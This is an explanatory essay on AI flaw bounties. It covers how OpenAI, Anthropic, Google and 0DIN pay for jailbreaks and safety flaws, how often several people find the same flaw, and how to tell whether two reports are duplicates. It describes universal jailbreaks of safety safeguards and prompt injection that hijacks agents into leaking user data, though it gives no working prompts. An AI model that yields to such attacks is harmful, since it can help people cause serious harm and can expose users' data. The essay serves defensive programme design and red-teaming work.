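# How to Reward the Discovery of Dangerous AI Capabilities and Model Flaws When Many People Find the Same Thing

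## What AI flaw bounties pay for and why duplicate reports matter

An AI flaw bounty is a payment that an AI developer, or an intermediary company, promises to outsiders who report valid problems in an AI system. The practice comes from software security, where companies have long paid independent researchers for bugs, and it reached the behaviour of AI models late. In August 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was preparing to pay for ways around its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company yet had a formal process for paying people who found safety flaws in chatbot output. Two years later OpenAI was offering $50,000 for a single finding of that kind.

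A flaw here is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that lets someone violate its safety, security or use policy. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model give output its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a whole set of prohibited questions, and each programme decides how large the set is. In an early test of its safeguards, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten forbidden queries in detail, while OpenAI uses a set of five.

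A dangerous capability, unlike a flaw, is an ability of a model that could help cause serious harm, such as the ability to assist with biological weapons. A model may have a dangerous capability that its safeguards hide completely, and a jailbreak may work on a model that has no information useful to an attacker. Showing that a model has a dangerous capability takes elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. A finding is anything a reporter submits, whether a flaw or evidence of a dangerous capability.

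Whoever receives the findings must then check each one for validity, severity and duplication, which security teams call triage. A duplicate is a report of something that another person has already reported, or that the developer already knew. Suppose two tenants in the same building each tell the landlord that the front door no longer latches. The locksmith learns nothing new from the second report, but the landlord learns that the fault is easy to discover and should be repaired soon. If the landlord had promised $50 for reports of broken locks, it is not obvious whether the second tenant should get any of it.

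Reports of AI model flaws are hard to triage, partly because people disagree about what counts as a flaw, and a bounty programme has to settle that before it can decide whether to pay. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, discussing cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help.

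### What the main programmes pay for

OpenAI's largest published reward for a jailbreak is $25,000. In April 2026, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered that amount "to the first true universal jailbreak to clear all five questions". The questions were about biological safety, and a single prompt had to get answers to all five from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI might make smaller awards for partial success, but it promised nothing to the second person to find a complete jailbreak.

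On July 9 OpenAI (2026) made the scheme continuous and private and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Since July 27 the scheme has covered GPT-5.6 and later frontier models, and OpenAI tells participants about changes. The July announcement offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak" and drops the word "first", so it is unclear from the public terms whether a second finder would now be eligible.

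On March 25 OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers, for instance, attacker-planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak the user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI steers people who have them toward its private campaigns. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy.

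OpenAI pays up to twice as much for an ordinary security hole as for a universal jailbreak in biology. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company raised base rewards for critical vulnerabilities in its core products to as much as $30,000. Exceptional ones can still earn a base reward of up to $100,000.

Anthropic makes the same distinction between public and private. Its public bounty covers infrastructure and code. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report and gives one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. It gives people who find jailbreaks an email address for reporting them. The policy also shows how a researcher can be the first outsider to report a problem and still file a duplicate. Anthropic was already working on a broad fix for ways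 to bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool, and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Researchers can't inspect this internal work, so they have to trust the company's account of it.

Anthropic has run invitation-only bounty programmes for jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that hosts them. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 for "novel" universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks, first on safeguards it had not yet released and then on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had seen on public forums rather than discovered themselves. Anthropic has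 not announced a higher maximum since. In mid-2026 it opened a HackerOne channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, without saying in the announcement whether it pays for submissions.

In October 2025, Google moved its rewards for flaws in AI products into a single programme, having already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related issues (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and alignment issues as outside the programme's scope. The base reward is capped at $20,000, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum payout at $30,000. On duplicates, Google (2023) stated only, in guidance for its generative AI products, that issues it already knows about earn nothing.

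Unlike the other programs, Mozilla's 0DIN buys flaws in other companies' models, including those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Under terms updated in October 2026, it pays between $500 and $15,000 depending on severity. It rates jailbreaks from low to high, which in practice limits payment for them to about $5,000. It reserves the top band for findings such as a way to extract enough of a closed model to replicate it. A finding must be unreported and affect the latest generation of a model. Researchers can send a short abstract first and hear within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much 0DIN might pay for it. Once 0DIN has a contract with the finder, it contacts the affected company, which can opt in to receive the details.

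| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Published rule on duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology; private | $50,000 | First only in April 2026; July announcement gives no rule |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking, proprietary leaks, account abuse; no jailbreaks | None stated at launch | None stated at launch |
| Anthropic, invitation-only | Universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields | $25,000 (2025) | Had to be "novel" in 2024; no rule in the 2025 announcement |
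| Google AI programme | Security and abuse flaws in AI products; no jailbreaks | $30,000 | Known issues earn nothing (2023 guidance) |
| 0DIN | Flaws in other companies' models, jailbreaks included | $15,000; about $5,000 for a jailbreak | Early finders share or receive reduced rewards |

These programmes are unusual in paying for AI flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting a vulnerability, 40% ran a bounty of some kind, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded no bounty for universal jailbreaks at three large model developers, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, and listed Meta's programme as limited to privacy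 and security issues.

Policies that mentioned AI were more likely to cover problems that resembled ordinary security holes. Piao and colleagues found that all nine mentions of unauthorised data access were in scope, as were ten of fourteen mentions of prompt injection, but only three of eleven mentions of jailbreaks. The jailbreak sample is small and the data stop in August 2025, but the low figure fits what OpenAI and Google have done since.

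Which AI flaws vendors should accept is disputed, but vendors that do accept them usually pay at least as much as they do for other bugs. Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same scale as for any other bug, nine paid more than for most traditional bugs of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Whether jailbreaks belong in a bounty

The argument against paying bounties for jailbreaks is that the money may not buy a lasting fix. When a researcher reports a conventional vulnerability, engineers can close it, and the developer's product stays more secure. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contrast such loopholes with abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and call for protections against exploitation at scale. A model that can explain chemistry to a student can also explain it to someone with worse intentions, and no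 patch cleanly separates the two uses. Piao and colleagues quote Google's further reasons for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and complete mitigation may be infeasible. If that is right, a developer that pays for each jailbreak will always have more to pay for.

Other vendors in the study gave reasons for turning away AI reports more generally. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the reported behaviour was expected of a model. Five cited results that nobody could reproduce reliably, a real difficulty with systems that can answer the same question differently on two tries. Kotsovinos and Flynn argue that a product's feedback button is a better channel for reporting bad content because it records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

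The point about the user's own session doesn't apply well to AI misuse because it comes from conventional security, where the usual concern is an attacker who harms other users of a service. When someone asks a chatbot about biological weapons, the user is the potential attacker, and the people at risk may never have used the chatbot. Bounty programs can address reproducibility by setting a threshold, such as the 50% that OpenAI sets for agent hijacking.

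Impact is harder to grade, but a programme can do it. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that first measures how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Its example is Log4Shell, a 2021 vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have rated as serious, but the same discovery would score zero today because every scanner detects the bug. Under its 2023 guidance, Google applied a cruder version of this test and did not reward harmful answers that were already available online.

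Jailbreak resistance is improving, although Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that perfect resistance is probably not possible for any developer at present. 0DIN runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model, and *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports how many still worked on successive Claude releases: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. These are 0DIN's own counts, and the company sells testing tools. The Fable 5 count is also a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to the model before testing had finished. Even so, a drop that large suggests that work on jailbreaks does make models more resistant.

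The scarcity of jailbreaks matters more to the argument than whether they can be fixed, because a developer can choose which ones to pay for. Single-question jailbreaks are plentiful, but universal ones are rare enough that, as of Anthropic's June statement, no tester had found one for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. A bounty limited to universal jailbreaks and scored against a fixed list of questions is likely to have few winners, and the developer can predict its budget. It also pays for work that a feedback button will not attract. In Anthropic's ten-query test, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total, an average of over 16 hours each, and few people will put in that much time unpaid.

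Refusing to pay for jailbreaks is therefore reasonable in most cases, such as the rude language named in OpenAI's public rules, but hard to justify for universal jailbreaks in fields where the output could help kill people. OpenAI and Anthropic both roughly follow this distinction, with public programmes that reject jailbreaks and private ones that pay for dangerous ones.

### What a second report is worth

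Concentrating the money on a few hard targets makes duplicates harder to handle. Everyone in the Bio Bounty attacks the same model with the same five questions, and OpenAI selected the participants for relevant experience, so some of them may well find the same weakness. The first report gives the developer nearly everything it needs to fix the flaw. A second may add a cleaner demonstration or a variant, but it often adds almost nothing about the flaw itself. A developer that paid ten finders $50,000 each would spend $500,000 on one fix.

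A second report of the same flaw can help a developer judge how easily others can find it. Discoverability is one of the four things that Anthropic's draft scale measures, along with the gain in capability, its breadth, and the effort needed to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. A technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. It gets the full score if it is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. If a developer has rated a flaw as obscure and a second person finds it independently a week later, the developer should reconsider that rating. If the second person copied it from a public forum, the technique is already public, which is worse. The developer learns little about how exposed the flaw is only when the second report comes from the first finder under another name, or from a friend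 the first finder told.

Rediscovery is also becoming more likely in neighbouring fields such as software security. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will cut its disclosure deadline for serious software bugs to 30 days in 2027 because AI makes others more likely to find the same flaws.

The second person to find a jailbreak has done the same work as the first and can use it just as well. If four equally fast teams will all find a $50,000 flaw and only the first gets paid, each can expect $12,500 on average. Some will spend their time on other work instead, and the developer will lose searchers who might have found the next flaw. Others may share their jailbreak elsewhere. A non-disclosure agreement restrains only the people who signed it, but many capable jailbreakers never joined a private programme, and Pliny's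 screenshots show how readily a public audience forms. Paying later finders gives them a reason to report the flaw and keep it quiet, but it also uses money that could have gone to new flaws and tempts people to manufacture duplicates.

### The decisions a designer faces

A programme designer should start by estimating how many people will find the same flaw, since a programme that expects few duplicates hardly needs elaborate rules for them. The next step is to define a test for whether two reports describe the same flaw, because two jailbreaks may share no words but exploit one weakness, or look alike but need separate fixes. After that, the designer can choose between a first-only rule, which gives the whole reward to the first valid report, and sharing the reward, as 0DIN does. If the reward is shared, the designer then sets the shares.

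Evidence of dangerous capabilities needs separate rules, because there may be no flaw to patch, and a second team that gets the same result has replicated it, which can be worth paying for. The program's designer must also set the size of the reward, considering what else a finder could do with the finding, and decide how long the finding stays secret and whom the developer tells in the meantime. Each of these choices gives someone a reason to cheat, by withholding a finding until it is worth more or by filing it under several names, so the designer must review the rules for ways to exploit them. Someone also has to read every report, now that AI tools write many of them, and judge it in a way that finders will trust.

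## Estimating how many people will find the same flaw

The rediscovery rate is the share of findings that someone else finds independently within a stated time. If outsiders report 100 different flaws to a developer in a year, and other people report 15 of those flaws again within 90 days, the 90-day rediscovery rate is 15%. The rate means little without the time limit, because somebody will probably find almost any flaw a second time given long enough. A developer that takes a year to fix a flaw will therefore see more duplicates than one that takes a week, even if the same people are searching both products.

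The number of searchers matters just as much. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw within a month, and everyone searches independently. If a given member of a group of five finds it, the chance that at least one of the other four also does is about 19%. In a group of 20, the chance is about 62%. So when a given member finds the flaw, a first-only rule would seldom leave anyone who found it unpaid in the small group, but more often than not it would in the large one.

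### What the older software studies measured

Some of the earliest figures on rediscovery came from a debate over whether outsiders should look for vulnerabilities at all. In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that two people rarely find the same vulnerability, so a well-meaning researcher who publishes one mostly alerts attackers to something they would never have noticed. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) checked this claim against Microsoft's security bulletins. Microsoft had announced 288 vulnerabilities between 2002 and 2004 and credited outside reporters for 182 of them. For 14 of these (7.7%), two or three people had found the flaw independently, which Ozment confirmed from their published reports or by writing to them. Three people reported one of these flaws within nine weeks, the last six days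 before the patch came out.

Ozment could count only the duplicates that arrived while Microsoft was still working on a patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw afterwards. For the 14 repeated flaws, that period ranged from 43 to 758 days. Microsoft may also have failed to credit some later reporters, so Ozment thought the figure was probably too low.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation studied people who keep flaws secret in order to use them. They used a private group's data on more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) from 2002 to 2016. They divided the period into equal intervals, and at the end of each one they counted the vulnerabilities that somebody else had made public and removed them before continuing. The median share made public per interval was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and 5.76%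 for one-year intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was about 40%.

Even with the window fixed, the same data can give different annual rates. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit survives 6.9 years on average before someone discloses the vulnerability, using a model in which the risk is the same every year. That implies a rate of about 13% a year, more than twice their median of 5.76%. The two calculations use different subsets of the exploits, and a median gives little weight to years with unusually many disclosures, so anyone who quotes one of these figures should say which it is.

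Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, assembled a much larger set: 2,679 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL encryption library, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two parties had found it, and the vendor's own security team could be one of them. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The rate for OpenSSL was 3.5%, but its records are poor. For example, they list only one finder for Heartbleed, a notorious 2014 vulnerability that two groups found within days of each other.

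For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within about a month of the first report. A developer may therefore learn fairly quickly which flaws get duplicate reports, although this pattern is partly due to patches, which stop further reports.

The result also depends on what counts as a duplicate. In an earlier version of the paper, from July 2017, Herr and colleagues put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. They then found that some of the duplicates in Chrome's database were repeat reports from the same person or from Google's automated testing system. After they removed these and rechecked the Firefox records, the rates for both browsers fell by about three percentage points.

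| Data | Who counts as a second finder | Window | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 Microsoft vulnerabilities, 2002–2004 | Another outsider who reported it to Microsoft | First report to patch | 7.7% |
| Private stockpile of over 200 exploits, 2002–2016 | Anyone who made the vulnerability public | 90 days | 0.87% |
| The same stockpile | The same | One year | 5.76% |
| The same stockpile | The same | 14 years | About 40% |
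| 2,679 vulnerabilities in four open-source products, 2009–2017 | Another party who reported it, including the vendor's own staff | First report to patch | 12.7% |

The stockpile figures are much lower than those for browsers and phones even over the same time window. At three months, the stockpile's rate was 0.87%, while Herr and colleagues found rates of 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. A more likely explanation than the difference in windows is that the people searching were looking for different things. The private group wanted vulnerabilities that would work in an attack and stay secret, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups use different techniques from people who report bugs publicly. Ablon and Bogart's method also misses anyone who found the same vulnerability and kept it secret, so the result would have been the same even if a spy agency held half the stockpile.

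A bounty designer needs to know how often a second person will report a flaw to the same developer before it is fixed. The Microsoft and browser studies measure something close to this. The stockpile study does not, so its low figures are weak evidence that a bounty will receive few duplicates. They are more useful for estimating how long an unreported flaw will stay hidden.

### Duplicates in bug bounties

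Figures from bounty programmes are higher. Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues put duplicates at 30–40% of submissions in *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2021). They give this figure as background to their own research, which consisted of focus groups with competitive hacking teams, so it is best treated as a rough guide. They attribute the duplicates to competition between researchers, who may spend weeks on the same bug although only the first submission earns anything.

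This 30–40% is a share of reports, whereas a rediscovery rate is a share of flaws. If people report one flaw eleven times and nine other flaws once each, half of the 20 reports are duplicates, but only 10% of the flaws have a second finder. Now suppose 35 of every 100 reports are duplicates, so the 100 reports describe 65 flaws. If nobody reported any flaw more than twice, 35 of the 65, or 54%, would have a second finder. If a few obvious flaws drew most of the duplicates, that share would be far smaller. A designer needs the share of reports to budget for triage and the share of flaws to estimate how often a reward rule will apply.

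Bugcrowd, which connects businesses with outside bug hunters, gave Herr and colleagues rediscovery rates from its own records. The rate was lowest for the most severe bugs, at 16.9%, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two of its five severity tiers. This may be because less severe bugs are often easier to find. A programme that pays only for serious flaws should therefore receive fewer duplicates than one that accepts all flaws, if the same number of people are searching.

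### What changed when searchers began using the same AI models

All of those figures date from before people could use an AI model to search for flaws while thousands of others used the same model. Many people were doing this by the spring of 2026. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of vulnerability reports from researchers using large language models. Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, wrote to a mailing list for people who handle security in open-source software, and several of them replied with their own experience of duplicates.

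Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, wrote the next day that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issue within the embargo period, the agreed time for keeping a finding secret while developers fix it. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) said that different groups were reporting the same kernel issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people were reporting "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once.

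Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer, drafted a passage for the kernel's official documentation warning that bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that the Linux 7.1 documentation includes the passage and tells bug reporters to treat such bugs as already public.

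These are first-hand accounts from people who see the submissions, not studies. Bagnall's estimate of a third is a guess that covers bugs of every severity and has no time window. It is not far above the 26–28% that Bugcrowd recorded for its middle tiers almost a decade earlier. The speed at which duplicates arrive looks more unusual. On Android in 2015 and 2016, the average gap between the first report and the next was nearly a month and a half. In Chrome, though, duplicates already arrived most often in the first week.

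The stronger reason to think that AI has changed the pattern is that duplicates are arriving quickly even though there are many bugs to find. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux kernel release was roughly 500 for several years and has risen to nearly 2,000. If two groups each picked 50 bugs at random from a pool of 2,000, they would share only one or two. When maintainers regularly receive the same bug from different groups within days, the groups' tools are probably leading them to the same places.

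People probably find the same flaw because they give the same model the same code and ask similar questions. The models are unlikely to be repeating secrets learned from other users. A developer quoted in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* pointed out that embargoes last 14 days at most, far less than the time it takes to train a new model.

Not everyone on the mailing list had seen many duplicates. ROI AI (2026), posting from an AI company's sales address, wrote that it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and that nobody had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate. If a third of that project's bugs drew two reports each, one report in four would be a duplicate, and the chance of sending twelve without a duplicate would be about 3%. If only 12.7% of the bugs did, the rate from 2017, the chance would be roughly 24%. ROI AI's experience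 would be evidence against a rate as high as Samba's, at least for that project, if the maintainers had finished checking all twelve reports, but ROI AI said only that no one had complained so far. The company also has an interest in maintainers welcoming AI-generated reports.

Two people can also find related flaws at about the same time without using AI and without their discoveries being independent. In May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had reported a serious Linux vulnerability called Dirty Frag and was keeping it under embargo until the 12th. On the 7th another developer, who didn't know about the embargo, published details of a closely related flaw, and Kim had to disclose early. That developer told iTnews that they had found the flaw by reading a public code change and that no AI was involved. A programme that counts this as independent rediscovery will overestimate how easy the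 original flaw was to find, so it should ask later finders what led them to it.

### Estimating what two teams have missed

The overlap between the flaws found by two groups of searchers can also give a rough idea of how many flaws nobody has found yet. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch carry a mark.

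Say team A finds 40 flaws in a model and team B, working separately, finds 30, of which 12 are also on A's list. Team B has found 12 of A's 40 flaws, or 30%. If A's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws in the model, then B has found about 30% of the total. Since B found 30 flaws, the total must be about 100:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither has found. A few mistakes in matching the two lists can change the estimated total a lot. It would be 150 with 8 shared flaws and 75 with 16.

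The calculation assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other flaw to be found by the other team. In practice, some flaws are easy to find and both teams find them, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too small. Suppose a model has 20 easy flaws and 500 hard ones. Each team finds 15 of the easy flaws, and they would share about 11 of those by chance. Team A also finds 25 of the hard flaws and team B finds 15, and on average they share less than one. The teams would again report 40 and 30 flaws with about 12 shared, so the formula would again give 100, although the model has 520.

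Shared tools cause the same error. Ozment listed similar tools among the likely reasons for rediscovery, along with obvious flaws in new products and rushes to look for a newly discovered type of flaw. If both teams rely on one AI model, the flaws it cannot recognise will appear on neither list, and the formula will estimate only how many flaws that model can find. *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026) makes a similar point about shared blind spots. Sprague is the chief executive of HackerOne, which makes money from human bug hunters, but the reasoning still holds.

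A developer can reduce the problem by choosing teams with different tools and backgrounds. But it shouldn't let them divide up the work, because teams that search different areas will find few of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too high. If the teams worked separately but in similar ways, 100 is best treated as a minimum.

This bias matters much less for predicting duplicates. If the next participants resemble teams A and B and use the same tools, they will probably keep finding the same easy flaws, and the observed overlap is the right basis for estimating how often. But the developer would be wrong to conclude from the many duplicates that few flaws are left.

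### Applying these figures to jailbreaks

All of these rates come from conventional software, and the rates for jailbreaks could be higher or lower. Everyone in OpenAI's Bio Bounty has the same narrow target, while people looking for bugs in a browser can spread out over millions of lines of code, so the bounty should produce more duplicates. But a universal jailbreak is very hard to find, and if no more than one participant succeeds, there are no duplicates.

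Jailbreaks can also transfer from one model to another. When 0DIN tested new Claude releases, some of the known jailbreaks in its catalogue still worked on each one. Everyone who starts by trying known techniques on a new model may therefore find the same jailbreaks on the first day. A programme that accepts these jailbreaks should expect a burst of duplicates after each release, which it can avoid by trying the known techniques itself before it opens.

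Transfer is still a poor substitute for data on overlap. A bounty designer needs to know whether different people will come up with the same jailbreak, and transfer only measures whether a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. A technique that took one expert six months to devise might work on every model on the market without anyone else ever finding it.

Organisers of public red-teaming competitions, in which many people attack the same models for a fixed period, can measure overlap directly. They need to keep every successful submission, including those that earn nothing, with its date and the entrant's name. They can then group the submissions by the weakness exploited and count how many weaknesses had a second finder within a day, a week and a month. They should also ask entrants which AI tools they used and whether they started from a published technique, to separate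 independent discoveries from copies.

A new programme has no records of duplicate reports, so it may have to use a range from software flaws until it does. For a programme of moderate size, it would be reasonable to start by assuming that someone else will also find between a tenth and a third of flaws, mostly within a month. If there are many participants and they all use the same few AI models, the designer should plan for more than a third, and for some duplicates to arrive on the same day as the first report.

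## Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw

In software, two reports are duplicates if one repair would remove both problems. The clearest versions of this rule come from companies that run audit contests for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Many contestants read the same code and report the same bug, so judges constantly have to group reports. CodeHawks' *Payouts* defines duplicates as issues with the same root cause, meaning the underlying defect that produces one or more visible failures. In its example, two people report that the code never checks for an empty address. One rates the problem high because users could lose funds, and the other rates it low because users could lose precision. Their reports are duplicates because the missing check is the root cause of both. A third report, that users lose precision because the code divides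 before it multiplies, is separate even though it describes the same consequence as the second.

Under Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, two reports are duplicates if fixing the root cause of one "in a reasonable manner" would also stop the attack in the other from working.

Reports of the same flaw can differ in quality. For full credit, Code4rena expects a report to demonstrate both the root cause and the worst damage the flaw could do. Under Code4rena's *Awarding*, a judge can give 25%, 50% or 75% of a full duplicate's share to a report that misses the worst damage. In a worked example with 19 reports of one serious bug, an ordinary full-credit report earns $17.05 and a 25% report earns $4.26. Judges can compare the reports because they read them all together after the contest closes. A bounty that runs all year may have paid for a weak report months before anyone shows how serious the flaw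 is.

Other organisations use different tests. Sherlock's *Criteria for Bug Bounty reports validity* lets judges treat a mistake that appears in several places, even in different contracts, as one issue. MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older guide for the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, bases the decision on whether the vendor could fix each bug independently. For most software bugs, MITRE's test gives the same result as Code4rena's.

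Even in software, replacing the one-fix test with an automatic shortcut is risky. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) examined crashes that automated tools had caused in one program by feeding it vast numbers of altered inputs, and used the program's later fixes to trace those crashes to nine bugs. Counting crashes by the parts of the code that each input ran gave 57,044 "unique" crashes. Counting them by signature, meaning the last three functions in progress at the crash, gave 595. The signature method also grouped different bugs together, with about 16% of signatures matching more than one bug. One rare bug had only two crashing inputs, both with signatures that other bugs shared, so anyone relying on signatures could have discarded it as a duplicate.

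### Why the one-fix test is harder to apply to models

A flaw in a model often can't be traced to a faulty line of code. A developer can respond to a jailbreak by blocking the exact prompt, training the model to refuse similar prompts, adding a filter or releasing a new model. Each fix would stop a different set of other jailbreaks, so whether one fix stops two jailbreaks depends on which fix the developer is considering.

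MITRE's question and Code4rena's can then have opposite answers. A developer can always block one exact prompt and nothing else, so by MITRE's wording every prompt is a separate flaw. But if a new model counts as one fix, all the jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue that worked on Claude Opus 4.8 but not on Fable 5 were a single flaw, which is absurd. Code4rena's requirement that the fix be reasonable rules out both extremes, but it leaves much to the judge's discretion.

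The effects of retraining are also hard to predict. If a developer trains a model to refuse ten reported prompts, the model might learn to refuse any prompt that uses the same technique, whatever the topic. Or it might learn to refuse only prompts that closely resemble those ten, so the technique still works in others. An engineer who understands a software bug can usually say in advance which crashes a patch will stop, but a model developer has to test the retrained model to find out what it now refuses.

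Some AI flaws do have an ordinary root cause. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public event in which hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. While judging the reports, the organisers discovered that they had connected OLMo to its safety filter, WildGuard, more permissively than they expected. When the filter flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. Many of the reports reflected this setting directly or indirectly, so a single change might have stopped jailbreaks that looked unrelated.

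The participants could not see that setting, and outsiders testing a commercial model usually can't see such details either. A programme for AI flaws should therefore leave the diagnosis to the developer rather than copy Code4rena's requirement that reporters identify the root cause. It can fairly ask reporters to show what the flaw lets someone do.

### Counting the same four reports in five ways

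If nobody knows the root cause, the judges have to compare what they can observe. They can match jailbreaks by exact text, general technique, prohibited topic, model version or the safeguard each one defeats. Suppose Asha, Ben, Carla and Dan each send a developer one report. Ben's prompt differs from Asha's by only two words, and none of the four has seen the others' work.

| Reporter | Exact text | Technique | Topic | Model version | Safeguard defeated |
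|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Prompt 1 | A | Biology | 1 | Input filter |
| Ben | Prompt 1, two words changed | A | Biology | 1 | Input filter |
| Carla | Prompt 2 | A | Chemistry | 2 | Input filter |
| Dan | Prompt 3 | B | Cybersecurity | 1 | Input filter |
| **Distinct findings** | **4** | **2** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

At $10,000 for each distinct finding, the developer would owe between $10,000 and $40,000 for the same four reports, depending on how it matches them. Matching by technique and matching by version both give two findings but group the reports differently. By technique, Carla's report is a duplicate of Asha's and Dan's is new, while by version, Dan's is the duplicate and Carla's is new.

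Comparing the exact text of reports is easy but catches only copies. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) used this method on 8,414 records of malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions that an AI agent can load. Removing exact copies left 7,562 records, and ignoring differences such as spacing and blank lines removed only 23 more. According to the benchmark's documentation, these counts do not show how many independent attacks there were.

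Software that groups texts by similarity does better, but it can group them by writing style instead of technique. *SoK* (2026) tested this on prompt injection templates from several public test collections. Within a collection, two templates that used the same set of techniques landed in the same group 98% of the time. Across collections, they did so only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for pairs chosen at random. Duplicate bounty reports come from different people who write differently, so the result across collections is more relevant. Similarity software may help a judge spot copied reports, but the judge shouldn't rely on it to decide whether two people independently found the same flaw.

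Matching reports by topic fails in a programme that covers only one topic, because every report after the first would be a duplicate. OpenAI avoided this in an earlier version of its biology bounty, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), by paying for breadth. It offered $25,000 for the first single jailbreak prompt to clear all ten questions, which counted as one finding, and $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten using several prompts.

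A model's version is also a poor test of whether two reports describe the same flaw, since an old jailbreak that works on a new model is usually still the same flaw. But the developer needs to know the version to reproduce the attack. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted developers, who wanted to know the model, its version, the reporter's location and whether the reporter had used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

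A report of an old flaw can deserve payment if the developer believed the flaw was gone. Code4rena normally excludes problems listed in earlier audits, but a judge may accept one that the client had confirmed and should have fixed before the contest. The same exception would make sense for a jailbreak that starts working again after a model update.

Matching reports by safeguard counts everything that gets past the same filter as one flaw. This is right if someone has configured the filter badly, but otherwise it is too broad. Dan's technique has nothing in common with Asha's, and training the filter to recognise hers may do nothing to stop his.

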